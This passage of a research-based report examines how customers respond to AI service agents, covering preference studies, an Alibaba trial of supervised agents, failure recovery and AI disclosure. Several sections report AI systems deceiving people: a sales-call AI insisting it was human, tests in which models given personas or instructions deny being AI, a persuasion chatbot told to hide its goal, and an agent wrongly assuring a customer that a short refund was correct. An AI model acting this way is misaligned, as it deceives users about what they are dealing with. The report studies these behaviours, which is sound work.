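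Most participants chose the AI, 69.6% in the first of these experiments and 63.2% in the second. Those who chose the AI and got it rated the conversation much higher than people who talked to a human did. The AI had no such general advantage among those who had asked for a human. Another language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference lay in how people received them.

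This result seems to reflect mostly personal taste, although at first it looks like evidence that control matters. If people resented losing a choice, everyone who got the wrong partner should have given lower ratings. But both mismatched groups gave ratings similar to those of people who asked for a human and got one, and those who asked for a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied. The people who stood out were those who liked the idea of talking to an AI and then did so.

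Talking to the AI also made people more likely to choose an AI for a future emotional conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% said they would, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The shift occurred even among people who had originally asked for a human. In another study, conducted with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

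The experiment gives limited support for forcing customers to try a company's AI agent. Everyone in it got a patient, competent listener, and the human alternative was a stranger in a text chat. The AI did not have to solve anything. A bank customer who has to use an AI agent and still has the $84 charge an hour later will come away with a less favorable view of AI than the participants did.

### The company's motives

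In *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots*, Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023) studied real exchanges between people and bots, in the laboratory and in the field, in settings including coffee shops, hotel bookings and phone companies. People rated identical service lower when they thought a bot had provided it. Castelo and colleagues attribute this to a belief that companies automate to cut their own costs at the expense of service to customers.

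They then looked for ways to remove the penalty. Customers rated the bot no worse than a human when the company shared its savings through a discount, and higher than a human when the bot was clearly better. According to the University of Alberta, where Castelo works, the higher-rated bot in one of these experiments was far faster than the human and answered every question. Castelo advises companies to buy the best technology available or compensate customers with lower prices, and suggests that some would do better to wait until good bots become affordable.

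The discount is limited evidence about motives, because customers might dislike the bot as much as before but accept it for a lower price. Better service could also win them over, whatever they thought of the company's reasons. The stronger evidence is that people gave the same service a lower rating and also believed that the company had automated for its own benefit. However, their annoyance with the bot may have come first and led them to suspect the company's motives.

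Gartner found in 2026 that customers use outside AI tools about three times as often as company chatbots, which helps distinguish objections to the company from objections to the machine. Among customers who use generative AI, 58% had used it to complete a task for them, rather than only to answer a question. The figure was 74% among business customers.

People who disliked AI as such would avoid both company chatbots and outside AI tools, but the comparison leaves several other explanations open. A customer has more control with an outside tool because she can open it when she likes, ask it anything and leave without losing her place in a queue. Its provider has no stake in whether the bank refunds her $84. The tool may also be much better than a chatbot the bank bought several years ago, and she may already have it open for something else. Keller, the Gartner analyst, blames the poor results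 of company chatbots mainly on a mismatch with customers' expectations, because customers want chatbots to act and many still only answer questions.

Outside tools are limited too, since ChatGPT cannot see the cardholder's account or cancel the charge unless the bank grants access. She may use it to find out her rights and write a complaint, then call the bank and ask for a person. In that case, the outside tool does not replace the company's channel. Gartner's figures show which AI customers turn to, but the fairest test of whether they object to the company's motives would offer them the same AI agent under the bank's name and under an independent one, so that only the owner differed.

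### When people prefer the machine

People sometimes prefer a machine because it is not a person. UX Psychology's *Do Users Prefer Chatbots Over Humans?* describes five studies by Jin, Walker and Reczek (2024) on shopping for embarrassing products, such as anti-diarrhoea medicine. People were more willing to deal with a clearly identified chatbot than with a human, because they thought the chatbot was less able to feel emotions or judge shoppers. Human-like features reduced this advantage by making the chatbot seem more capable of judging.

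Shi and colleagues found a similar motive in conversations about emotions. Participants expected a human listener to be more supportive than an AI but also more judgemental, and both expectations strongly predicted which they chose. A customer who has missed three loan payments might well prefer to tell an AI agent rather than a person, even if she distrusts the bank that runs it.

Job interviews are personal and matter a great deal to the applicant, so they should be a hard place for AI to win acceptance. Qin, Lu and colleagues list them among the settings where people resist it. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested AI interviews with real applicants for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that belongs to the call-centre group Teleperformance. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly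 assigned about 67,000 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It also told them that a human would review the interview and decide whether to hire them. Applicants in the other groups also knew that a human would decide.

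Seventy-eight percent of the applicants who made a choice picked the AI. Applicants assigned to the AI did slightly better than those assigned to a human and showed little sign of resentment.

| Outcome | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Accepted the offer, among those who received one | 92.1% | 93.6% |
| Likelihood of recommending the company, out of 10 | 8.97 | 8.84 |
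| Reported gender discrimination in the interview | 3.3% | 6.0% |

The differences in acceptance and recommendation were not statistically significant. Only 14% of the invited applicants completed the survey behind the last two rows. Applicants also found the AI less natural to talk to. Recruiters had expected the AI to do worse on job offers and retention, but applicants in the AI group were 17% more likely to get a job and still be in it a month later. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive.

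Convenience probably explains much of the 78%. Applicants could talk to the AI as soon as they were invited, while a human interview took longer to arrange. Among those who applied online or by phone, 82% chose the AI, compared with 69% of those who came to a recruitment office, where a recruiter asked them to choose and the time saving was presumably smaller. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a clear majority chose the AI even with a recruiter in front of them. In the online group, the AI called applicants who had not yet answered, explained how it worked and asked for their choice, which may have nudged some towards it.

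Applicants' opinions about AI made only a modest difference to whether they chose the AI interviewer. Among those who answered the survey, 65% of applicants who thought AI would affect them badly at work still chose it, compared with 77% of those who expected to benefit.

The experiment also allows a rare comparison between preferring a human and refusing a machine. Because applicants were randomly selected to get a choice, about 22% of those assigned to the AI would presumably have picked a human if asked. Yet only 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI. Most applicants who would have preferred a human seem to have gone along with the AI. They wanted the job and would have lost a chance at it by walking out. Some may also not have answered the AI's call, which would not count as a refusal.

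Applicants may also have chosen the interviewer they thought would make them look better. Those who chose the AI scored lower on language and analytical tests than those who chose a human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports on a follow-up by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who modelled what happens when employers notice this pattern. In their model, if an employer treats choosing the AI as a sign of weakness, less able applicants end up worse off than if they had no choice.

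Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, but the company had no role in the analysis. A more serious limit on applying the results to automation is that the AI only asked the questions. Job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study strongly preferred a system in which a human made the decision, and a human still made it for the applicants in the Philippines.

### Which explanation fits which setting

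A general dislike of machines predicts very little about whether customers will use an automated agent for a routine request. A customer checking a delivery date or a balance will usually take the faster route that works, and any remaining reluctance is due more to gatekeeper aversion than to the word "chatbot". Dislike of machines predicts more when the customer wants someone to understand her particular circumstances. An embarrassed customer, however, can find a machine more comfortable because of the same quality that makes it seem cold.

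Control matters most when a company removes an existing choice, or when the system makes a decision that could hurt the user. A passenger who finds the ticket counter closed and an applicant rejected by software both want a person they can turn to. Improving accuracy helps them, but the evidence from job seekers suggests that it does not replace the right to appeal. Control explains people's feelings less well during a pleasant conversation, where getting the wrong partner did little harm.

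Suspicion of the company's motives predicts ratings better than it predicts use. Castelo and colleagues found that it made people less satisfied and less willing to return, but a customer can distrust her bank's motives and still use its AI agent because it is quick. Suspicion is more likely to change her behaviour when the company gains if she gives up, as with a refund claim. It could also explain the popularity of outside AI tools, but better software and greater freedom would explain that equally well.

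Objections about control and motives are easier to address than a fixed dislike of machines would be, because a company can keep a person available and pass on part of its savings. But both remedies cost money, and a company that adopted an AI agent mainly to cut its wage bill has the least reason to pay for them.

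## What happens after an automated agent fails?

Keeping a person available costs a company money, and how much it helps depends partly on what the customer went through before reaching that person. Failure recovery is what a service does to put things right after an error. A failed automated agent can leave an unsolved problem, an angry customer or both, and these need different remedies.

Suppose the bank's AI agent tells the cardholder that the $84 charge is valid. She needs someone who can open a dispute. If the agent has given her the same answer three times, she may also want someone to admit that the bank wasted her time. An apology alone won't get her money back. If an employee opens the dispute but doesn't mention the AI agent, she may recover the $84 but still give the bank a poor rating and refuse to use the agent again.

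### Handing over the case

When a human takes over, the customer may have to start again. Dada and colleagues describe a "warm" transfer, in which the first employee explains the case to the second before leaving, and a "cold" one, in which the second employee gets no context. The people they surveyed strongly disliked cold transfers, which are more common. Chatbots have typically offered only cold transfers, so a cardholder who has spent 3 minutes typing out her problem has to explain it again.

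Companies have a reason to prefer cold transfers between employees, because a warm transfer occupies two of them at once. An AI agent, however, can write a summary of the case in seconds without taking up a second employee's time. Keller, the Gartner analyst, advises companies to have their chatbots pass on whatever information they have collected. But a summary helps only if the employee reads it, and if the AI agent misunderstood the dispute, the summary may be wrong too. A summary doesn't shorten the queue either, which is why Kagan and colleagues also recommend faster access to an employee after a chatbot has failed.

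### Supervised AI agents at Alibaba

In August 2024, Alibaba tested assigning a human supervisor to each of its AI agent's chats from the start, so it did not have to find someone when a problem arose. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports the results, which cover 647 workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. The workers were freelancers who worked remotely and usually served about three customers at a time.

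Alibaba classified each chat as a standard problem that the AI agent could attempt or one that needed a human throughout. It randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the AI agent on standard problems and handle all other chats themselves. The other 345 workers handled every chat without the AI agent. The trial ran from 15 to 31 August, and the researchers used the first two weeks of the month, when neither group had the AI agent, as a baseline.

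The AI agent looked up the customer's order, asked questions to pin down the problem and followed the company's standard procedures to fix it. A worker could take over in three situations, and then had to finish the chat:

- **Technical escalation:** a monitoring program detected that the request had gone beyond the AI agent's abilities.
- **Emotional escalation:** a second monitoring program detected frustration or doubt in the customer's messages.
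- **Worker-initiated escalation:** the supervisor stepped in before either program had raised an alarm.

On average, standard chats were about 15% shorter with the AI agent, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same problem within seven days did not clearly change. The main estimate was a rise of 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance. Analysing the data by hour instead of by day gave a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points, so the AI agent may have left slightly more problems unsolved. Repeat contacts were already common before the AI agent arrived, following about 44% of the workers' chats in the first half of August.

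To see where the lower ratings came from, the researchers paired each of 11,069 chats that the AI agent had handled under supervision with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone. They matched the chats on characteristics such as problem type, the worker's past performance, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message was.

| How the chat went | Share of the AI agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating out of 5 |
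|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker-initiated escalation | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 percentage points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| AI agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

A chat that would have taken a worker 8 minutes took about 4 when the AI agent finished it alone, but about 12 when a worker took over because the customer was frustrated. The table shows ordinary percentage changes, converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates. The paper quotes those estimates as if they were already percentages, which makes the chats that the AI agent finished alone look 64.6% shorter.

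Technical takeovers took longer than having a human throughout but otherwise worked as well. In one example transcript, a customer who had paid 653 yuan for a product received a refund of only 598. The AI agent apologised, then replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A worker took over, checked the order number, found that the refund had left out a service fee and promised to return the difference. The customer soon confirmed that it had arrived.

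The low ratings for chats that the AI agent finished alone are harder to explain, because these customers waited half as long and came back no more often. When each type of chat is weighted by its share, these chats account for about two-thirds of the overall drop in ratings, far more than the emotional escalations do. The researchers suggest that customers disliked how the AI agent communicated. Castelo and colleagues found that people rate identical service lower when they think a bot provided it, which could also explain the low ratings. Some customers may have given up instead of coming back, and only about one in six customers rated their chat.

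Workers in the AI group did slightly better on the chats that the AI agent could not attempt. These chats were about 2% shorter, and customers rated them 0.09 points higher. The workers switched away from these customers less often, presumably because the AI agent had taken over some of the other chats they would have been handling at the same time. These chats made up 94% of the total, so the lower ratings on standard problems did not reduce the average rating across all the chats workers handled.

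Alibaba gave the AI agent to all of its workers on 1 September, the day after the trial ended. This analysis came too late to influence that decision, but a 0.41-point drop in customer ratings did not delay the rollout.

Alibaba's AI agent was an early one, from May 2024, and it handled only easy, standard problems, which made up less than 10% of chats at the time. Workers still took over from it in 65% of those chats. A current AI agent would probably need far fewer technical takeovers, and Alibaba could let it attempt harder problems. It is less certain that it would anger fewer customers, because harder problems also give customers more to be angry about.

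### Why late takeovers went badly

The monitoring program tended to escalate emotional cases late in a chat, after the customer had become thoroughly frustrated, while technical and worker-initiated takeovers happened much earlier. The worker had been supervising the chat and could see what the AI agent had written, so the poor results with angry customers suggest that passing on the history of a case is not enough.

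Workers also seem to have tried less hard with customers who were already angry. They sent 8.9 messages on average after an emotional escalation, compared with about 10 after other kinds of takeover. A language model that the researchers used to score the transcripts rated workers as taking the initiative in explaining or following up in 44% of emotional escalations and 57% to 58% of the other takeovers. After emotional escalations, their questions were also less useful and their solutions weaker, but they showed about as much empathy.

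The researchers compare this to learned helplessness, the psychological term for giving up after learning that effort makes no difference. A worker who takes over a chat with a furious customer may expect it to end badly whatever she writes, so she makes less effort, which gives the customer another reason to be angry.

Some of the evidence that workers made less effort after emotional escalations is weak. They contributed a smaller share of the conversation, but a worker who joins late has less of it left to contribute to. They also took about a second longer to reply than after technical escalations, but that difference could be due to chance. The evidence that they sent fewer messages and scored lower on initiative is more convincing, although an angry customer who leaves early would reduce both.

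Alibaba's pay system may have made it easier for workers to give up. They received a quality bonus on chats that needed a human throughout, but their pay for standard problems apparently depended only on how many chats they completed. That gave them little financial reason to spend time calming a customer the AI agent had upset. The same pay rule applied after technical escalations, so it cannot explain the whole difference in effort. But it would matter most where a good outcome took the most work.

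A more serious problem is that Alibaba randomised workers rather than types of escalation. Emotional escalations are, by definition, chats in which the customer became frustrated. The researchers compared them with chats that had started similarly, but many of those customers would have stayed calm whoever served them. Part of the 0.93-point drop in ratings therefore probably reflects which customers get angry rather than what the AI agent or the worker did. Worker-initiated takeovers may also look better than they were, if supervisors chose chats they thought they could save.

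A better test of timing would randomly vary the level of frustration at which the program calls a worker. Earlier calls should leave fewer customers furious, but they would also interrupt some chats that the AI agent was about to resolve, and each interruption uses a worker's time. The researchers suggest that full-time supervisors might notice frustration sooner, although these supervisors would spend their days with angry customers and could lose touch with ordinary service work. Early takeovers also require somebody to watch the chats, so they are probably among the first things a company loses when it reduces supervision.

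### Calming an angry customer

A company can try to limit customers' anger before a human takes over, for example by promising less about what its chatbot can do. In *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues analysed nearly 35,000 chats between customers and a mobile phone company's chatbot. Angry customers tended to be less satisfied when the chatbot appeared more human-like. The researchers then ran experiments to find out why.

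In an experiment with 419 angry participants, those whose problem went unsolved thought worse of the company if the bot had looked and talked like a person. Participants expected more from a human-like bot, so they were more disappointed when it failed. The difference disappeared when the bot solved the problem, or when people were warned beforehand not to expect too much. A bank that gives its AI agent a name and a friendly face therefore risks its reputation mainly in disputes the agent cannot settle.

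Apologies can help too, but the evidence comes from an easier setting. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people imaginary conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, apologised and fixed it. The mistakes were a wrong reservation time, an academic reference that did not exist, and career advice based on a gender stereotype. Participants chose between two apologies at a time, which could be a bare "I'm sorry", one that explained how the mistake had happened, or one that acknowledged the trouble it might have caused.

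Overall, participants preferred apologies that explained the error and liked bare apologies least. About half of those who chose an explanation said they appreciated knowing what had gone wrong. But when the agent had given stereotyped advice, participants preferred a sympathetic apology, and some thought that blaming the training data was an excuse. When the agent had invented a reference, participants had no clear favorite.

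Participants in this experiment had not experienced the mistake themselves, and every version ended with a successful repair and a satisfied user. The results therefore show which wording people like once the problem is solved, but not whether an apology helps when the problem remains. In earlier research that Ashktorab and colleagues review, apologies that acknowledged and explained the error increased trust and willingness to return more than compensation alone did, although compensation could produce more satisfaction at the time. A $10 credit might improve the cardholder's rating today, while an honest explanation of why the AI agent rejected her claim might make her more likely to use it again.

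Customers may also not believe that the employee who takes over is a person. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied this in a year-long randomised trial at a meal-delivery subscription company. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises the trial, which involved 138 employees and over 250,000 chats. The AI suggested replies for employees to send and did not talk to customers itself. The company gave employees access to it at different times during 2021.

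With these suggestions, employees replied 22% faster and customers' messages became more positive. But when a chatbot had already failed the customer, slower replies worked better, because very fast ones made the customer suspect the employee was another bot. A bank could instead have the employee introduce herself and mention a detail of the case, which would reassure the cardholder without making her wait, although the trial did not test this.

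In their *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, Zhang and Narayandas report that the share of AI suggestions that employees used word for word was 1.8 percentage points lower when the chatbot had just failed to understand the customer. The employees may have wanted to sound less like a machine, or the failure may have reduced their own confidence in AI, but Zhang and Narayandas could not tell from the data which explanation was right.

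Better wording had little effect on customers who were complaining about the same thing again. Employees with AI suggestions answered these customers quickly, but the customers' mood barely improved, because many of the complaints concerned recurring faults, such as late deliveries, that neither the employee nor the AI could fix in a chat. Similarly, a good apology from the bank's employee will probably matter very little to the cardholder if the shop charges her $84 again next month.

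### Whether customers come back

Customers may also stop using an automated agent after it fails. Gartner found that only 27% of customers would be willing to try a chatbot again after a negative experience. Keller calls this a "leaky bucket", because each failure can put a customer off for good even while the chatbot improves. If three-quarters of customers really did stop after one failure, even a fairly reliable agent would soon run out of willing users.

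The real loss is probably smaller, partly because many of these customers were already reluctant to use a chatbot. In the same survey, 49% said they would have used one in their latest contact if the company had offered it. The two questions are not quite comparable, but if the same people answered both and interpreted them similarly, the bad experience reduced willingness by 22 percentage points. That is still a large loss, nearly half of those who had been willing.

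People answering a survey also don't have a problem to solve at that moment. A cardholder who says in March that she won't use a chatbot again may try the bank's AI agent in June if it is midnight and the phone line is closed. Her annoyance may have faded, and she may want only her balance. But people can also overstate their willingness to return, so some of the 27% may never go back.

When the telecommunications company replaced its phone tree with voice-based AI, callers at first spent longer with the machine and asked for a human more often. Both increases were temporary, while complaints fell and stayed lower. Callers still complained more when the system failed to recognise their words, so they had adjusted to a system that was imperfect but better than the phone tree. They were already used to starting with a machine on that line, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about customers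 who can avoid the machine altogether.

The best evidence would come from company records comparing how customers next seek help after a failed chat with how similar customers do so after a successful one. Until companies publish such figures, the 27% figure is better read as a sign that failures discourage users from returning than as a forecast of how many will return.

A bank that followed Gartner's advice to start with the problems a chatbot reliably solves would let its AI agent answer questions about balances and card replacements, and send disputed charges straight to employees until the agent could handle them. The bank would lose fewer customers to bad first experiences, but it would automate less of its service at first, even if customers were willing to try the agent.

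## Does telling people they are dealing with an AI drive them away, and do companies hide it?

A bank that keeps its AI agent away from disputed charges gives up some of the savings from automation. It could instead let customers think the agent is a person, which might avoid the lower ratings people give to service they believe comes from a bot. How much a company gains by avoiding disclosure, or telling users that they are dealing with an AI, depends on how many people disclosure puts off. That number varies enormously between kinds of conversation.

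### The loan calls of 2019

In the best-known experiment on disclosure, *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker, offering to renew a loan. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot reduced purchases by more than 79.7%.

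Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. The result held when the researchers accounted for people who hung up, so disclosure also seems to have changed the minds of those who stayed on the line.

Suppose a lender's chatbot calls customers without disclosing that it is an AI and sells a renewal to 20 of every 100, earning the lender $50 each time. Disclosure would cut sales to about 4 and earnings from $1,000 to $200. The lender would therefore earn $8 more per call by not disclosing, and if it cared only about money, it would not disclose unless complaints, fines and lost goodwill cost more than that.

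Disclosing later in the call reduced sales less, but by then customers had heard much of the pitch believing a person was making it. Customers who had used AI before also reacted less badly. Far more people have used AI now than in 2019, so a lender would probably lose fewer sales from the same announcement today.

These calls were also an unusually hard test for disclosure, because the customers had not asked for a call and could hang up without leaving any problem of their own unsolved. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the experiment measured a single response within a minute. Customers had little time to judge the chatbot, so the announcement could weigh heavily in their decision. The cardholder who calls her bank about an $84 charge, by contrast, has a reason to stay on the line and can judge the AI agent by whether it opens the dispute.

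### Truck drivers, debtors and callers

Disclosure did much less harm when the call offered paid work. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, ran a trial with YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform. They randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to different versions of a call from the platform's voice chatbot dispatcher. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot.

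A platform can make up a loss of that size by calling only about 12% more drivers, while the lender in the earlier experiment would have had to call nearly five times as many customers to make up its loss. The comparison is rough, because responding to a dispatcher is a smaller commitment than taking a loan.

Xu and colleagues also made the chatbot sound more human by adding interjections and filler words. Drivers became at least 5.6% more likely to respond, talked for about 25% longer and were about 10% more likely to say they would accept an order. Human-like speech improved results even when the chatbot had disclosed that it was an AI, and the platform is now adopting it. The researchers attribute the improvement to greater trust, since drivers also gave the chatbot more information. But some drivers may have paid less attention to the disclosure once the voice began to hesitate like a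 person. If so, a company can comply with a disclosure rule and still benefit from people thinking a human is calling.

Small talk can also make an exchange with an AI feel awkward and leave people less satisfied, according to *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026). Participants imagined asking an AI representative for help with an online order, and some versions of the AI chatted about the flu season first. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that reactions also differ by country. Human-like design made Brazilian participants more engaged and trusting but did not have that effect on all groups.

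The AI debt collectors that Choi and colleagues studied did not say they were machines, but their synthetic voices were easy to recognise. A Chinese consumer-finance company randomly assigned some overdue debts to AI callers for the first few days and others to human callers throughout. On the first call they answered, borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI than on a human within 10 seconds. But the share who promised to repay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and the share who repaid that day was 18 points lower. Those who made a promise to the AI were also more likely to break it.

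Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. The AI's conversational ability was also limited. It sorted borrowers' answers into seven categories and ended the call if an answer fitted none of them, so borrowers recognising it as an AI cannot explain all of its weaker results. Human callers took over on the sixth day, but a year later borrowers who had first heard from the AI had still repaid about 1% less of the original late payment.

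If promises to machines do count for less, a debt collector has the same reason as a loan seller to pass off an AI as human, since both want the person on the line to give something up. Disclosure seems to do a company much less harm when customers call because they want something.

The evidence on calls answered by AI comes from Upfirst, which sells AI receptionists to businesses. It analysed 450,702 incoming calls to 503 businesses. *AI Customer Service* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, says hang-ups were about 20% lower when the receptionist said it was an AI.

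This does not show that disclosure kept callers on the line, because Upfirst did not assign it at random. Businesses that told callers they might record the call also had fewer hang-ups, though callers have little obvious reason to like that notice. Businesses that take care over such notices probably also set up their receptionists well. All the settings together explained only about 13% of the difference in hang-up rates between businesses, and many callers hung up within seconds, before they had said anything. Still, if disclosure drove away most callers, as it drove away most loan customers, businesses that disclosed would probably have had far more hang-ups.

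### Trials with language models

Newer trials show that people will deal with an AI that identifies itself, but the trials rarely compare it with one that doesn't. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a randomised trial of Javo, a sales agent built on a language model, on 100 websites between May and September 2026. Tannenbaum's company sells Javo. On 20 sites with human sales staff, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with Javo went on to buy, book or become a promising sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Each conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with a person.

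Every AI agent in the trial introduced itself with the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant", so the trial cannot measure the effect of disclosure. It does suggest that an agent can disclose itself and still sell as well as people do. However, the comparison with human staff leaves out visitors who saw that line and never typed anything. In a separate comparison that includes them, revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than with no agent, so any revenue lost because the label drove visitors away was less than the revenue the agent added.

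*Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) comes closer to the question. It is a registered plan for a trial with 8,000 customers of a large technology company, whose AI agent phones people to arrange appointments. In one group, the agent gives its name and the purpose of the call. In the other, it also explains why an AI is calling, for example because the customer can get an earlier appointment. The registry lists no results. Unless both groups learn that the caller is an AI, the trial will not be able to separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of offering a benefit.

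People who know whether they are talking to an AI or a human do not always prefer the human. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT and others with another participant, and the researchers told everyone truthfully which it was. Participants preferred the AI's advice, though neither adviser changed how much they gave. Similarly, few applicants in the Philippine job interviews refused to talk to an interviewer that had told them it was an AI.

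No published trial seems to have randomly varied whether customers who contact a company for help are told they are dealing with a modern AI agent. Any estimate of the harm from disclosure at the cardholder's bank is therefore a guess, but the harm is probably much closer to the truck drivers' 11% than to the loan customers' 80%.

### What companies have done

Having a reason to hide an AI does not prove that companies do so. A design is opaque if it hides from users that an AI is acting, what the AI decides, or how to reach a human. A company can hide that an AI is acting by saying nothing, giving the AI a human name and manner, or having it deny being an AI.

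The clearest documented cases of companies not disclosing an AI come from the field experiments themselves. A lender and a freight platform both had chatbots phone people without telling all of them that the caller was a chatbot. The appointment agent that Grabe and Lübke studied introduces itself by name by default, but it may well also say that it is an AI.

An AI that phoned someone to sell an investment product insisted that it was human, in a call exposed by a Chinese television programme, according to 快科技's *AI装真人客服电话推销 机主两个问题直接戳破* (2026), a technology news report. The person who answered asked it to recite a classical essay and multiply 432.5 by 5,467. It did both fluently, which few human salespeople could, and still claimed to be human. Calls like this may come from fraudsters rather than established companies, and one recording cannot show how common they are.

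Surveys suggest that many customers do not know whether they are dealing with an AI. Aissist, which sells AI agents for customer service, cites a 2026 Twilio poll in which 81% of brands said their AI identifies itself immediately, while only 22% of consumers said it does. Some companies may overstate how often their AI identifies itself. But customers also deal with many companies, and they can miss or forget a label. The gap therefore doesn't show that 59% of companies are hiding their AI, but it is a reason to check what AI agents tell customers.

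The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, surveyed 503 British adults for *RealityTest* (2026). It found that 62.6% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, and about nine in ten of the experiences they described involved customer service. Customers can also suspect that a human is a bot, as the meal-delivery customers did when employees typed quickly.

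Companies can also pass off people as AI. Meta's AI agent, Muse, can phone businesses on a user's behalf to book a table or a haircut. Koebler reported in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (September 2026) that Meta was testing having call-centre workers place some of the calls. Meta had announced the calling feature publicly, but told employees in a confidential post that Muse could now hand requests to "a trained human agent". It is unclear how many calls the workers placed.

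One employee wrote that a tester, who learned only afterwards that a person had made the call, was worried about what they had shared thinking only an AI would see it. Another feared headlines saying that Meta's AI was "not good enough". A company that sells AI has a reason to look more automated than it is, whereas a bank replacing its call centre may want to look less automated. Muse's users could be harmed because they trust machines. For example, someone who prefers a chatbot for buying anti-diarrhoea medicine might not want a stranger in a call centre to book their doctor's appointment.

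### Whether an AI admits it when asked

A customer who suspects she is talking to an AI can ask, but whether she gets an honest answer depends on the language model and the deployer's instructions. For example, a bank might name its AI agent Sophie and tell it to act as a friendly member of the service team, without intending it to deny being an AI.

Giving a model a simple human persona can be enough to stop it disclosing that it is an AI. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested six models in text, using 20 versions of the question of whether they were AI. With a plain "helpful assistant" prompt, most of the models disclosed it almost every time. With the prompt "You are female called Jane who is 20 years old", most did so less than half the time. When instructed never to say they were AI, all six disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of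 cases.

*RealityTest* used questions written or spoken by people in 49 countries and set them in realistic situations, such as a conversation with a bank's customer service. Across 17 text models, the share of direct questions that got a clear admission of being an AI ranged from 8% to 92%. The rate was 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 86% for its later GPT-5.1, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate. Across six speech models, the range was 10% to 57%. The researchers then varied the instructions for the three best text models and the three best speech models.

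| Instruction to the model | Share of direct questions that got a clear admission |
|---|---|
| None | 75–91% |
| Play a role, such as a customer service agent | 52–78% |
| Play the role and never say you are AI | 3–27% |

The remaining answers included evasive replies as well as lies, since both counted as failures to disclose. The 8% to 92% range covers customer service, scams and AI companions, and models disclosed that they were AI more often in customer service than in scams. Newer models may be more honest.

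Still, a deployer can usually get a model to claim to be human. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, gave a human persona to one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers asked each model questions such as "Are you a bot?" 100 times, and none ever admitted to being an AI. A company could easily have its AI agent do the same, though the tests don't measure how many companies give such an instruction.

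Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to disclose that they are AI whenever a user asks directly, whatever role the deployer has given them. Labels are easier to add, but a deployer can leave them out, and a phone call has no screen to show one. Even with the instruction "Always disclose you are AI when asked", models disclosed it less than 25% of the time when another instruction told them to hide it.

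A model that admits to being an AI when asked would help only the customers who ask. When *RealityTest* asked people what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI, only 31% gave a direct question. Others asked about the speaker's life or set a task, as the person in the Chinese sales call did. That call also shows that a task is a poor test, because an AI can now do it better than most people.

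### The duty to disclose in Europe

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, so customers don't have to ask. The article does not specify how, so a label above a chat or a spoken line at the start of a call could presumably be enough.

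*Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) notes that US telephone-consumer law counts AI-generated voices as "artificial". Aissist advises companies that they need prior consent for outbound AI calls in the United States, and reports that California will ban large businesses from presenting a chatbot as human starting in 2027.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether labelling a chatbot changes anything. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with the same chatbot, which tried to persuade them on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, and another saw an "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its methods and an order to hide its goal.

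| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

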